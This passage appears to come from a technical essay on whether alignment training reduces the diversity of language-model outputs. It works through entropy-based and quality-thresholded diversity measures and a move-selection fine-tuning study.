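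The second part of the argument is that an ordinary sweep can't detect when a single answer covers several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* includes a prompt that asks a model to label a response as answering yes, no, both or other. Suppose a base model answers a disputed question 16 times, with eight answers for and eight against, while an aligned model gives both sides in all 16 answers. The base model's stances have an entropy of one bit and the aligned model's have zero, yet every reader of the aligned model sees both views. If the aligned answers are three times as long, a fairer test would compare the information in one aligned answer with the information in three base answers.

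Whether combined answers make up for the lost variety depends on the use. Someone asking for advice probably benefits from them. A researcher simulating a population needs some respondents who say yes and others who say no, which 16 balanced essays don't provide.

Lake and colleagues also found that a base model could imitate an aligned one without any training. When the prompt included example answers and hints about content, the base model's responses were as similar to the aligned models' responses as those were to one another. A sweep that varies the prompt as well as the temperature can therefore bring the base model into much of the aligned model's part of the plot. This doesn't show that the aligned model can reach the base model's part.

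*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) sets aside bad answers in another way, by measuring diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. By this measure, preference-trained models were more diverse in meaning than base or supervised fine-tuned ones. This result mostly supports Lake and colleagues, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence against them.

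A score of this kind can still hide a loss of variety among good answers, because a model that gives more good answers has more chances to give different ones. Suppose that 30 of a base model's 100 answers are good and all 30 are different. An aligned model gives 95 good answers out of 100, drawn evenly from only 40 ideas. Those 95 answers will include about 36 different ideas on average, so the aligned model scores higher. But 30 of its good answers will include only about 21 different ideas, compared with the base model's 30. The count per 100 samples matters to someone paying for each sample, while the count per 30 good answers shows whether training narrowed the good answers.

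The stronger evidence against Lake and colleagues comes from tasks where several answers are equally good. For example, aligned models favour certain numbers when asked for a random one, even though no number in the range is a mistake. In the Olmo 3 study, most of the diversity lost on mathematics was among correct answers.

Sha and colleagues offer the most precise test, because they calculated how much diversity a given accuracy allows. In a position with n legal moves, of which k are best, a player who chooses a best move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

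h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. The player reaches this limit by spreading its good moves evenly over the best ones and its mistakes evenly over the rest. With six legal moves, two of them best, and an accuracy of 80%, the limit is 1.92 bits. A perfect player could still have one bit, by choosing between the two best moves at random.

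During fine-tuning, the researchers tracked their models by sampling eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Models trained on one best move per position lost diversity in the first few rounds, faster than they gained accuracy, and often played almost the same way every time well before they played well. Their entropy fell far below the limit for their accuracy. Estimating entropy from eight samples gives somewhat low values (an even choice between two moves would average 0.90 bits, not 1), but that bias is too small to explain a near-total collapse.

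When the training data included all the best moves in each position, the models kept considerably more diversity at similar levels of accuracy. Much of what single-move training removed was therefore good play, lost because the training examples left it out. These results don't establish whether ordinary alignment discards good answers for the same reason, but they show that a model can lose good answers even when the loss isn't needed to improve quality.
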